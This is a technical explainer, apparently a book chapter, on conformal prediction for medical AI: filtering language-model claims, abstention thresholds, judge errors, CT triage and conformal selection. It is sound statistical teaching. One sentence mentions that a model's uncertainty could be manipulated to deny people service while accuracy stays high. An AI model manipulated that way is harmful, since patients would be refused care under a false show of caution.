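The smallest safe threshold for this answer is 0.62, because deleting every claim that scores 0.62 or less leaves only correct ones. An answer with no wrong claims has a safe threshold of zero. With 49 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the user takes the 45th smallest of the 49 safe thresholds, since 50 × 0.9 = 45. By the rank argument, a new answer's safe threshold is no higher than this value with a probability of at least 90%. In that case, every claim that remains after deletion is correct.

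The guarantee applies to the whole answer, so it is stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims are correct. But it does not cover what the filter removes, and deleting a correct warning can make an answer dangerous even if every remaining claim is true. Claims can also depend on one another. For example, "So halve the dose" makes little sense if the filter has removed the test result that justifies it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning, where each step has to follow from earlier ones.

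The filter can also delete the entire answer, which counts as a success because an empty answer contains no wrong claims. If as few as five of the 49 calibration answers contain a wrong claim with a confidence of 0.95 or more, the threshold is at least 0.95. The answer for the patient above would then keep at most its first claim, and many other patients would get an empty answer. A hospital should therefore check the share of empty answers and the share of correct claims that the filter keeps, as well as the guarantee.

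Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address this problem in two ways. They let the guarantee vary between questions, so an answer that would lose most of its claims at 90% might keep more of them at 70%. They also train the confidence score to retain as many claims as possible after calibration. Their method builds on the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues developed for overlapping groups, so it can also correct for topics on which the model is less reliable. Because the guarantee varies, the reader has to notice the confidence level of each answer.

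In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) tested a related filter on items that language models extract from documents, such as drug names and X-ray findings. The filter accepts items above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. It is meant to limit the share of wrong items among those it accepts. The researchers used GPT-4.1 on 1,000 US drug labels, and both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick on 100 radiology reports.

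| Documents | Limit on wrong items | Model | Items rejected | Accepted items that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels | 5% | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 97.7% |
| Radiology reports | 5% | Either | 100% | none accepted |
| Radiology reports | 10% | GPT-4.1 | 59% | 87.6% |
| Radiology reports | 10% | Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 87.0% |
| Radiology reports | 15% | GPT-4.1 | 42% | 84.9% |
| Radiology reports | 15% | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2% | 84.9% |

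At the 10% limit, both models fell short of the promised 90%. The paper claims a finite-sample guarantee, but the procedure picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration error is within the limit, with no allowance for chance. The paper also splits the data by item instead of by document, so items from one report can appear in both the calibration and the test data. This probably makes the test easier, and results on new reports could be worse.

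The drug labels look easy on average, but some sections are hard. In the section on use in children, 26% of the items were wrong, and no threshold could bring the error below 5%. With a separate threshold for each section, the filter rejected all the items on use in children, 60% of those on drug interactions and 42% of those on contraindications. With a single threshold, it accepted them all. These figures come from the preprint. In a shorter chapter from July 2026, Shrestha and Kim target coverage instead and report rejection rates of 9% to 13%.

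### Declining the whole question

A model can also abstain from questions it is likely to get wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yadkori et al., 2024) measures confidence by how well repeated answers agree, and the model declines to answer when confidence is below a threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the loss as 1 when the model answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or declines. Raising the threshold never increases this loss, so conformal risk control applies.

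The method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Someone who relies on the answers cares more about the selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions the model answers. The selective risk can be much higher, and it needs a different kind of calibration because it does not always fall as the threshold rises.

Agreement between answers is also an imperfect sign of correctness. If a model answers each of 100 questions the same way every time and is wrong on 20 of them, no threshold on agreement can separate those 20 from the rest. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in small models with three to eight billion parameters. On biomedical questions, one model using an agreement-based score could not reach an error rate below 15% without declining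 nearly everything. When the researchers tuned its threshold to a stricter target, the error rate stayed well above it. Adding a second score, from a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity, usually helped. It was less reliable on the hardest medical questions, and it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers often withhold.

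The right threshold can also differ between topics. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, group questions at several levels, such as all questions, subjects, and levels of difficulty within a subject. Each group has its own threshold. The method first applies the threshold of the narrowest group and moves up to a broader one if the question fails. The broader threshold therefore applies only to questions left unanswered at the narrower levels. These tend to be harder, so the researchers calibrate the broader threshold on those questions.

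In multiple-choice tests outside medicine, error rates with a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With a separate threshold for each group, two small models never exceeded the limit on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the models either declined every question or, in one case, still exceeded the limit slightly.

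The theory is weaker than these results suggest. The version that Salem and colleagues recommend uses the same data at several levels of the hierarchy, which adds an error of 34 percentage points in the worst case they measured, though less than one point on average. The method also tries about 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, but the proof does not correct for trying so many.

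A system can also learn its threshold after launch from users' reactions. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 and the current threshold is 0.6, so it answers, and the user gives a thumbs-down. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same wrong answer, so the method can update all of them at once. With 100 candidate thresholds, this makes the theoretical bound on the loss incurred while learning ten times smaller.

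Like adaptive conformal inference, the method makes no assumption about how the questions arise. The number of wrong answers above the permitted share grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so the excess rate shrinks over time. Lee and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions and simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, and report that it controlled selective risk. In medicine, the feedback is unreliable because a patient who likes a confident wrong answer will give it a thumbs-up.

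Language models seldom abstain at the right moments without such calibration. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 2,000 medical exam questions by adding an option to abstain, removing the most important fact from the question, or doing both. The table shows results for two models on questions from AMBOSS, a medical learning company. The prediction sets target 90% coverage.

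| Version of the question | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: average set size | GPT-4.1: abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 2.4 | not offered | 45% | not offered |
| Option to abstain | 74% | 2.7 | 0% | 34% | 37% |
| Key fact removed | 60% | 3.3 | not offered | 36% | not offered |
| Both | 60% | 4.1 | 0% | 25% | 45% |

GPT-4.1 never abstained, even when it got 40% of the questions wrong. The much smaller Qwen model abstained often, but almost as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones. The instructions may have discouraged abstention, since they told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort. Machcha and colleagues conclude from the larger prediction sets that offering the option to abstain makes models more uncertain. But the sets may be larger partly because they can include the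 abstention option itself.

Human annotators also judged whether a clinician would abstain on 49 of the incomplete questions, and said yes for 38. The models in this comparison, all from the Qwen family, abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. The paper describes this as 71% precision and 13% recall, and says that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining on every question would have given 78% precision, so these few abstentions show no ability to distinguish questions on which a clinician would abstain from the others.

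Newer models will not necessarily be better at abstaining. Machcha and colleagues found that Qwen models abstained slightly less when they reasoned before answering, and *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which training for reasoning made abstention worse. OpenAI withholds the token probabilities of its reasoning models, so methods that rely on these probabilities cannot be applied to those models, although methods based on repeated sampling still can.

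### When the judge is wrong

Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 automatic measures of report quality with the radiologists' verdicts. CheXbert's score, averaged over each patient's ten reports, had a correlation of −0.13 with the share of those reports that the radiologists accepted, which is not distinguishable from zero. GREEN, a language model that counts clinically significant errors, correlated best, at 0.70.

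CheXbert compares each generated report with the original, so a generated report loses marks for correctly mentioning a finding that is missing from the original. The radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 originals. CheXbert also treats all errors alike, so overlooking a collapsed lung counts the same as inventing a minor change in a bone. Measures of shared wording can be worse. Quach and colleagues accepted a sentence if its word overlap with a reference sentence was at least 0.4 on a 0 to 1 scale. "There is a pneumothorax" and "there is no pneumothorax" score 0.75 on that measure.

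A lenient judge does the most damage when the model returns several reports. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad reports, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one report in a set of five bad ones 41% of the time. Calibration then counts these sets as successes and sets a rule that stops sampling too early. In claim filtering, a wrong claim that the judge misses makes an answer's safe threshold too low. The abstention threshold is also too low when the judge marks wrong answers as right. An overly strict judge gives the hospital larger sets, shorter answers or more abstentions than it needs.

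Shrestha and Kim's figures for drug labels depend on such a judge. GPT-5-mini graded GPT-4.1's items and marked 2.3% of them wrong. If it missed 60% of the errors, the true error rate would be nearly 6%, above the 5% limit, and the calibration data would not show this.

The hospital can bound how much the judge's errors weaken the guarantee by having clinicians check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the filter has a 90% guarantee based on the judge's verdicts, and clinicians examine 100 filtered answers that the judge approved. If they find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of approved answers contain one. The guarantee based on clinicians' verdicts is then about 87%. This works only if the judge is nearly always right when it approves an answer, and CheXbert is far less accurate than that.

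Clinicians can also label the calibration set themselves, which makes the guarantee meaningful but doesn't improve the reports. Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated on radiologists' verdicts for 77 patients, with a target of 70%. Quach and colleagues' method found usable settings in at most six of 100 random splits. One version of SCOPE-Gen found them in every split, but it returned 8.6 of the ten reports on average.

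### New questions and new models

All of these guarantees except the online method's assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. If questions about rare diseases become more common, for example, a claim filter may fall short of its target. Weighting can correct for this when the hospital can describe the change in terms of a few topics, but estimating a likelihood ratio over free text is much harder.

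Patients also leave out facts that exam questions include. In the AMBOSS results, GPT-4.1 needed sets of 3.3 options instead of 2.4 when the key fact was missing, after the researchers recalibrated for the incomplete questions. A threshold calibrated on complete questions would probably have produced sets that were too small. Changes in how users phrase questions can have a similar effect. Salem and colleagues report that recalibrating on the new kind of prompt restored their error limits.

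A model update can invalidate the threshold even if the new model is more accurate, because the threshold depends on how the model's confidence relates to its errors. Shrestha and Kim tested two models that had similar overall accuracy on radiology reports. For findings that a report describes as definitely present, the confidence threshold was 0.50 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.998 for GPT-4.1. A hospital that switched from Llama to GPT-4.1 and kept the old threshold would accept nearly all of GPT-4.1's findings, about 17% of which were wrong. Smaller changes may be harmless. Salem and colleagues found that their method still worked after quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory.

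The hospital should therefore keep the model version, instructions and sampling settings fixed, and recalibrate whenever one of them changes. Public test questions are risky to use for calibration because a newer model may have been trained on them. Kontogeorgis and colleagues used only X-rays from the official test portion of their database because MedGemma had been trained on the rest.

For questions with short answers, the hospital can run the new model on the same questions and reuse its reference answers. Reports take more work, because somebody has to judge the new model's text. The radiologists in the MedGemma study made 24 judgements on each of 970 reports, about 23,000 in all, and those labels apply only to the reports they read.

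## Setting the threshold at which a model declines to answer

A model that can decline to answer usually does so when its confidence falls below a threshold. A hospital that can say how many referrals it would accept to prevent one error can calculate the threshold directly. Otherwise, it can set a maximum error rate for the cases the model answers and use labelled cases to find a threshold that meets it. To be 95% confident that this error rate is at most 5%, the hospital needs at least 59 labelled cases that the model answers, and more if any of the answers are wrong. A common shortcut is to answer whenever the prediction set contains a single label, but this does not guarantee that the error rate among the answers stays below α.

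### Pricing errors and referrals

Chow's rule, from papers of 1957 and 1970, compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from referring the patient. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a referral. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1−p, so the model should answer when 1−p is below c and refer the patient otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, for which a two-class model answers when one class has a probability above 0.8.

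The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing a brain haemorrhage, 10 to a false alarm and 2 to a referral. If the probability of a haemorrhage is p, the expected loss is 100p for answering "no haemorrhage" and 10(1−p) for answering "haemorrhage". To minimise expected loss, the model should answer "no haemorrhage" when p is below 2%, answer "haemorrhage" when p is above 80%, and refer everyone in between.

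The rule gives the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are correct. An error in a probability changes the decision only if the reported and true values are on opposite sides of the threshold. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so a model that reports 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 still makes the right decision. A model that reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.75 answers when it should have referred the patient.

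Hospitals may find it hard to agree on such costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives. The hospital can limit the selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) and have the model answer as many cases as that limit allows. Or it can set a minimum answer rate and minimize the selective risk, which suits a department whose radiologists can read only 30% of the scans.

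Here is how the two quantities might change with the threshold for 1,000 patients, using invented numbers.

| Confidence threshold | Patients answered | Wrong answers | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 56 | 80% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 24 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 10% | 4% |

In the last row, selective risk rises under a stricter threshold because the model's predictions for four patients are wrong but have confidence scores near the maximum.

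### Why a single label is not enough

Suppose a two-class test with exactly 90% coverage returns 800 single labels, 200 sets with both labels and no empty sets for 1,000 patients. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all 100 misses fall among the 800 single-label answers, 12.5% of which are wrong. This concentration of misses is unavoidable with two classes and no empty sets, whereas it was only a worst case with SpineNet's four grades.

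Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the general formula for two classes. If the method misses at a rate of exactly α, the error rate among single-label answers is

(α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

Empty sets lower this error rate because each one counts as a miss, but the hospital refers those patients instead of giving them an answer. If 40 of the 1,000 sets were empty and 800 still had one label, 60 of the 800 answers would be wrong, or 7.5%. With more than two classes, the formula gives an upper limit, because a set with two or three labels can also miss the correct one.

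Without empty sets, the error rate is at least α, since the share of single-label sets is at most 1. A stricter α does not necessarily lower it. At α = 0.05 the test has 50 misses, but if only 400 sets contain a single label, 12.5% of the answers are again wrong. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that favours single-label sets while maintaining coverage. If it raised their number from 800 to 950 at 90% coverage, still without empty sets, the error rate would fall to 10.5%.

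A hospital can estimate the error rate from unlabelled patients by counting the empty and single-label sets and applying the formula. However, the coverage obtained with any one calibration set differs from the target. If it is 87% instead of 90%, the 800 answers include 130 errors, or 16%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, who point out that earlier papers overlooked this, give a training-conditional version of the formula. The method may also give answers for few patients. In their experiment predicting whether chemicals biodegrade, no value of α gave a single label for more than about 40% of the cases.

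For two classes, the single-label rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold. With the usual score and a conformal threshold of 0.82, a label drops out of the set when its probability is below 0.18, so the set has one label exactly when the more probable label has a probability above 0.82. But the hospital chose 0.82 to limit misses among all patients, when it needed to limit errors among the patients for whom the model gives an answer.

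### Certifying a confidence threshold

The fixed-order version of learn then test can limit the selective risk directly. The hospital lists confidence thresholds in advance and tests them from the strictest to the most lenient. Each test considers only the calibration cases that reach the threshold and counts the wrong answers among them. The hospital stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed, or refers everyone if none did. With probability at least 1−δ, the selective risk at that threshold is at most α. The test uses the exact binomial distribution, so the calibration cases must be independent, which in practice means one case per patient. *When to Forget* (2026) uses the same fixed-order test to decide when AI agents may discard old information.

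In an invented example with 500 calibration patients, the hospital wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of the answers are wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Probability of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 130 | 1 | 0.8% | 1% | pass |
| 0.90 | 210 | 4 | 1.9% | 2% | pass |
| 0.85 | 270 | 9 | 3.3% | 13% | fail |

The hospital sets the threshold at 0.90, and the model answers for about 42% of patients. At 0.85 the observed error rate is also below 5%, but a model with a true error rate of 5% would produce an observed rate that low or lower 13% of the time.

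The next table shows the fewest answered calibration cases that can certify a threshold with 95% confidence.

| Limit on selective risk | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only answered cases count towards these numbers, so if the model answers for 40% of patients, the hospital needs about 150 labelled patients to expect 59 answers. If the first threshold tested is a confidence of 0.99 and only 40 cases reach it, that threshold fails even when all 40 answers are right, and the procedure stops before the hospital can test lower thresholds that might have passed. The list should therefore start at a threshold that separate data suggest will yield enough answers.

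*Learn then Test* (2021) demonstrated the method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with an error limit of 15% and 90% confidence.

### Choosing the measure of confidence

A certified threshold keeps the error rate within the limit for any measure of confidence, but with a poor measure the model answers for few patients. Recalibrating the probabilities often does not help. If the hospital shrinks every probability towards 50% without changing their order, the ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the selective risk at each answer rate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) analyses the gap between a real model and an ideal one that declines the cases it would get wrong, and shows why calibration alone cannot repair errors in ranking. The thesis also shows that someone could manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping its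 accuracy high, so a hospital shouldn't assume that every declined case is uncertain.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) tested the width of the prediction interval as a measure of doubt for numerical predictions on 18 tabular datasets. Wide intervals tended to go with large errors in the model's single best estimate. If one case had a large error and another did not, the case with the large error had the wider interval 72% of the time. But when one interval missed the true value and another contained it, the one that missed was wider only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

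Wide intervals, like sets with both labels, rarely miss the true outcome, so declining them removes many cases in which the interval was right. Rubi and Katz instead train two components to decide which cases to answer, one to detect intervals likely to miss and one to detect poor estimates. With the predictions held fixed, their method beat a width threshold on all 18 datasets, on a score that penalises both width and misses. The advantage disappeared on tasks where the outcome was nearly predictable. A hospital that uses intervals should first decide whether it mainly wants to avoid wrong estimates or wrong intervals, since the two call for different measures.

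### Sorting head scans into three groups

A single limit on the overall error rate doesn't separately limit the more serious errors. If 5% of answers may be wrong, every wrong answer could be a missed haemorrhage. Conformal triage sets separate limits for positive and negative answers, using two thresholds on the estimated probability of an abnormality. Scans above the upper threshold form a high-risk group, scans below the lower one form a low-risk group, and the model declines to classify the scans in between. Learn then test certifies each threshold. The upper one limits the share of normal scans in the high-risk group, and the lower one limits the share of abnormal scans in the low-risk group. If both limits must hold at once, the hospital divides δ between them. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also controls two kinds of error among answered cases.

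In 2024, researchers applied conformal triage to head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, using a model trained to detect bleeding. The model also detected tumours and other serious abnormalities. The researchers set the thresholds on 3,000 of the hospital's scans and tested them on about 6,000 more. They aimed for at least 90% of scans in the high-risk group to be abnormal and at least 95% of those in the low-risk group to be normal.

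With triage, the model declined to answer on 14% of the scans and raised eight false alarms, 5% of the high-risk group. A single cut-off with the same 95% target for negative answers raised 233 false alarms, 45% of the scans it flagged. These percentages imply that the single cut-off flagged about 520 scans, 285 of them abnormal, and triage flagged about 160, 150 of them abnormal. So nearly half of the abnormal scans that the single cut-off flagged were not in triage's high-risk group. Those in the uncertain group still get a radiologist's full attention, but any in the low-risk group might not.

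The study also shows why the calibration scans should come from the place where the model will be used. A neuroradiologist wrote a triage rule that flagged a scan if, for example, the model gave at least three slices a probability of 0.9 or more. On 827 carefully labelled scans, 92% of those flagged were abnormal, compared with 70% on the larger collection. Conformal triage was calibrated on scans from the larger collection and met its targets there, but on the 827 scans its low-risk group contained more abnormal scans than the limit allowed. The researchers attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from radiology reports and had probably missed some abnormalities.

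Even when the limit holds, many of the sick patients can end up in the low-risk group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an abnormality, and the model places 800 patients in the low-risk group, 5% of them abnormal. That group then contains 40 of the 100 sick patients. If only 5% of all patients were sick, the model could meet a 5% limit by calling everyone low-risk.

### Patients released without review

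Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this share directly in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They treated each patient's prediction set as a triage decision. A patient whose set contains only "low risk" goes home without review, and everyone else, including patients the model flags as high-risk, goes to a clinician.

The researchers trained two models to predict death from lung cancer within two years, one using clinical data and the other using measurements of the scans. In the training hospital's data, 60% of patients died within two years. The audit used a second collection of 123 patients, of whom 28 (23%) died. To adapt to the lower death rate, the researchers added a constant to each model's predictions on the log-odds scale so that the average prediction matched the death rate in a sample of 31 of these patients. They used another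 31 to set the conformal thresholds at a 90% target and examined the decisions for the remaining 61. The table gives averages over 200 random splits.

| Method | Clinical model: sent to review | Clinical model: share of deaths released | Scan model: sent to review | Scan model: share of deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% |
| One threshold, corrected for death rate | 42.5% | 39% | 48% | 41% |
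| One threshold per class | 96% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| Weights that assume label shift | 100% | 0% | 8% | 85% |

With the clinical model, the correction cut the review workload by more than half, but the system then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. When 23% of patients die, 90% overall coverage guarantees only 56% coverage for those patients, because all the misses could be in that group. Releasing the same number of patients at random would have released 57.5% of those who died, so the model did better than chance, but not by enough to justify releasing any patient without review.

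With a separate threshold for each class, the model released few of the patients who died, but it sent nearly everyone to review. At α = 0.1, a finite threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration sample, but the samples of 31 patients contained seven on average. In most splits the threshold was therefore infinite, so every patient's prediction set included "high risk" and no one could go home. Li and colleagues calculate that a hospital with this death rate needs 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of at least nine deaths.

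They present this shortage of deaths as the main obstacle, but their results suggest that the clinical model is also too weak. With 61 calibration patients, the chance of having too few deaths dropped from 77% to 1%, but class-wise thresholds still sent 85% of patients to review and released 7% of those who died. The model gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived only 69% of the time, and more calibration data cannot improve that ranking.

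The audit has limits. The researchers excluded 88 of the 211 patients in the second collection because their data or follow-up was incomplete. All 200 splits reuse the remaining 123 patients, so they show how much the results depend on the split, not how the system would perform elsewhere. The method of checking is more useful than the exact figures, because any hospital can count how many sick patients its system releases, as long as it uses separate cases for the count and for setting the thresholds.

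A release threshold also becomes less safe when the disease becomes more common. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, and of every 1,000 patients it releases, 10 have it, a risk of 1%. If prevalence then rises to 30% under label shift, the class weights are again 3 and 7/9. For every 1,000 patients the hospital used to release, it now releases 10 × 3 = 30 with the disease and 990 × 7/9 = 770 without it. The risk among released patients rises to 30/800, or about 3.8%.

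To keep the risk at 1% after such a rise, the threshold would have to give a risk of 0.26% at the original prevalence. Certifying this with 95% confidence takes about 1,150 released calibration patients, none of whom has the disease, compared with 299 for the original limit. A hospital that expects seasonal or regional changes in prevalence may therefore do better to collect new cases and recertify the threshold.

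### Slides from outside the model's scope

None of these thresholds protects against an input for which every available answer is wrong. TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer on microscope slides, adds a check for such inputs. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes the system and is the source of the figures here. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published an article on the system in June 2026.

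The system has three parts. A modified neural network keeps dissimilar images apart in its internal representation, which lets it estimate how far a slide is from the training slides. A filter removes image tiles that do not help distinguish the two cancers, such as those showing inflammation or dead tissue. Conformal prediction then returns a set containing one or both cancer types, and the system declines to answer when the set contains both.

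The main test used the image-recognition network Inception-v3, with 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing. On average, the ordinary network misclassified 14 of the 89. At a 95% coverage target, TRUECAM declined to classify about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than four of the rest, for a selective risk of about 5%. The coverage target did not guarantee this risk, since the system answers whenever the prediction set has one label. The risk stayed close to 5% because the system classified more than 80% of patients.

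With a stricter target, the system gave far fewer answers. At 99% coverage and without the tile filter, 1.9% of the single-label answers were wrong. According to the preprint, the modified network gave about six more patients a correct single answer than a competing method, an increase of 23%. This implies about 32 correct answers among 89 patients, so the system declined to answer for nearly two-thirds of them.

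To test the scope check, Zhang and colleagues added slides from 631 patients with cancers from outside the lung, mostly bladder cancers, which can look like lung cancer under the microscope. When half of the patients had such cancers and the system did not check for them, coverage was 47.8% instead of 95%. It could not have been above 50%, because neither lung cancer label is correct for those patients.

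When the check was set to catch 99% of the out-of-scope slides, the system also rejected 39% of the valid lung slides. At a more lenient setting, it caught 93% of the out-of-scope slides, and 95% of the slides it rejected were out of scope. But the test had more than three times as many out-of-scope patients as lung patients, so these figures imply that the system rejected about one valid slide in six. In a laboratory where 100 of 10,000 slides are out of scope, it would catch 93 of them and reject about 1,600 valid ones.

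TRUECAM also uses conformal risk control to account for out-of-scope slides that pass the check. When there are more of these slides, the system more often returns both labels and so declines to answer. This kept coverage near 95% across a wide range of mixtures of in-scope and out-of-scope slides. But the researchers worked with known types of non-lung cancer, and they acknowledge that an unexpected kind of slide could pass the check.

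### Strange and ambiguous inputs

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish between ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fit more than one label, and novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. In binary classification, they interpret a prediction set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. This makes sense when the score is the distance to the nearest training example with the same label, as in one of their experiments, because a novel input is far from both classes.

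With the usual probability score, an empty prediction set indicates an ambiguous input, not an unfamiliar one. The two class probabilities add up to one, so the set can be empty only when both are near 50%. If the model calls a bladder tumour lung adenocarcinoma with a probability of 0.99, the set contains that single label, and the prediction passes any confidence threshold up to 0.99. Chow's rule has the same weakness because it assumes the model's probabilities are correct.

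The best measure of strangeness depends on the model. For Inception-v3, Zhang and colleagues found that the average lack of confidence across a slide's tiles detected out-of-scope slides better than distance from the training data did. The opposite was true for two large models pretrained on many kinds of pathology images. With one of them, CONCH, the distance-based measure ranked an out-of-scope slide as stranger than a lung slide 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the confidence-based measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger models represent images well enough for distance to be meaningful.

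The two kinds of rejection also call for different responses. A pathologist can resolve an ambiguous slide with more stains or a second opinion. When a slide is strange, someone should first check whether the laboratory scanned the right tissue and sent the slide to the right model. If many strange slides come from one clinic, the hospital may need to retrain the model or stop using it there.

When a hospital uses both checks, it should fix the scope check first and apply it to the calibration cases, so that it sets the confidence threshold using the same kind of cases that the model will answer. If the hospital calibrates on all cases and adds the scope check later, the check may remove many easy cases along with the unusual ones, and the error rate among the remaining answers could exceed the certified limit.

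## Selecting cases to act on and handling the rest

A hospital with a batch of waiting patients can choose which ones to act on by comparing them with each other as well as with the calibration set. Conformal selection picks patients who appear to meet a criterion, such as having a disease, and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected patients who don't meet it. The remaining patients tend to be harder cases, so the hospital needs to calibrate their prediction sets on similarly hard cases.

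Selecting patients by the model's confidence puts unusually high scores in one group and unusually low scores in the other, so neither group resembles the calibration set, even if the whole batch does. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show how misleading ordinary prediction sets can then be. They screened molecules for activity against HIV and selected those whose prediction set contained only the label "active". Coverage over all molecules was close to the 90% target, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. About 10% of all molecules were selected and only 3% were active, so at least 70% of the selections had to be wrong. Even with a 99% target, more than 35% of the selections were wrong.

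### Testing each patient against the calibration set

Suppose a hospital wants to start treatment at once for patients who have a disease, without waiting for a confirmatory test. For each new patient, it tests the claim that she does not have the disease. The conformal p-value for this claim is

p = (1 + number of disease-free calibration patients who score at least as high) / (n+1),

where n is the size of the whole calibration set and a higher score means the model considers the disease more likely. A small p-value means that few disease-free patients looked as ill to the model as this one.

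The probability that a new patient is disease-free and has a p-value of t or less is at most t. To see why, suppose we pool the new patient with the n calibration patients and rank the disease-free ones by score. If the new patient is disease-free, her p-value is t or less only if she ranks in the top t(n+1). By exchangeability, she is equally likely to be any of the n+1 patients, so the probability that she has one of those ranks is at most t.

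The Benjamini-Hochberg rule, a standard method for testing many claims at once, then sets the cut-off. With m new patients and a false discovery limit q, the hospital

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m;
3. selects the k patients with the smallest p-values, or nobody if no k qualifies.

Here is an invented batch of ten patients, with 199 calibration patients and a 10% limit.

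| Patient | Disease-free calibration patients scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit (0.01 × rank) | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 11 | 0.060 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 to 10 | 20 or more | above 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.10 | no |

The rule selects three patients, all with p-values of at most 0.03. At a fixed cut-off of 0.03, each of the ten patients would have at most a 3% chance of being a wrong pick, so the expected number of wrong picks would be at most 0.3, a tenth of the three selected.

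This reasoning is only approximate because the cut-off depends on the same p-values, which all share one calibration set. Jin and Candès prove that the limit still holds when all the cases are independent draws from one population. The shared calibration set makes the p-values positively dependent, and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule remains valid under this kind of dependence. Jin and Candès also prove a version for exchangeable cases, such as molecules drawn at random from a fixed library.

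The criterion can also be a threshold on a number, and the threshold can differ between patients. For example, a clinic could look for patients whose cholesterol will be higher in a month than it is today.

A small calibration set can prevent the method from selecting anyone. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), or 0.005 with 199 calibration patients. In a batch of 1,000 patients with a 5% limit, the method can select k patients only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.00005k. Since no p-value can be below 0.005, it selects either at least 100 patients or none.

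### A limit for the batch, not the patient

The false discovery rate is an average over batches and calibration sets. If each batch has three selected patients, the share of wrong picks in a batch can only be zero, a third, two-thirds or one. A 10% rate could then mean no wrong picks in seven batches out of ten and one wrong pick in each of the other three. A batch with no selections counts as zero, so a 10% limit would also allow a method that selects nobody in nine batches out of ten and only wrong patients in the tenth.

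An individual patient's risk of being a wrong pick can also exceed the limit. Suppose the hospital selects 100 patients, of whom 90 clear the cut-off easily and each have a 2% risk of being a wrong pick, while the other ten barely clear it and each have a 32% risk. The expected number of wrong picks is five, which satisfies a 5% limit, but a doctor should not tell any of the ten higher-risk patients that her diagnosis is 95% certain.

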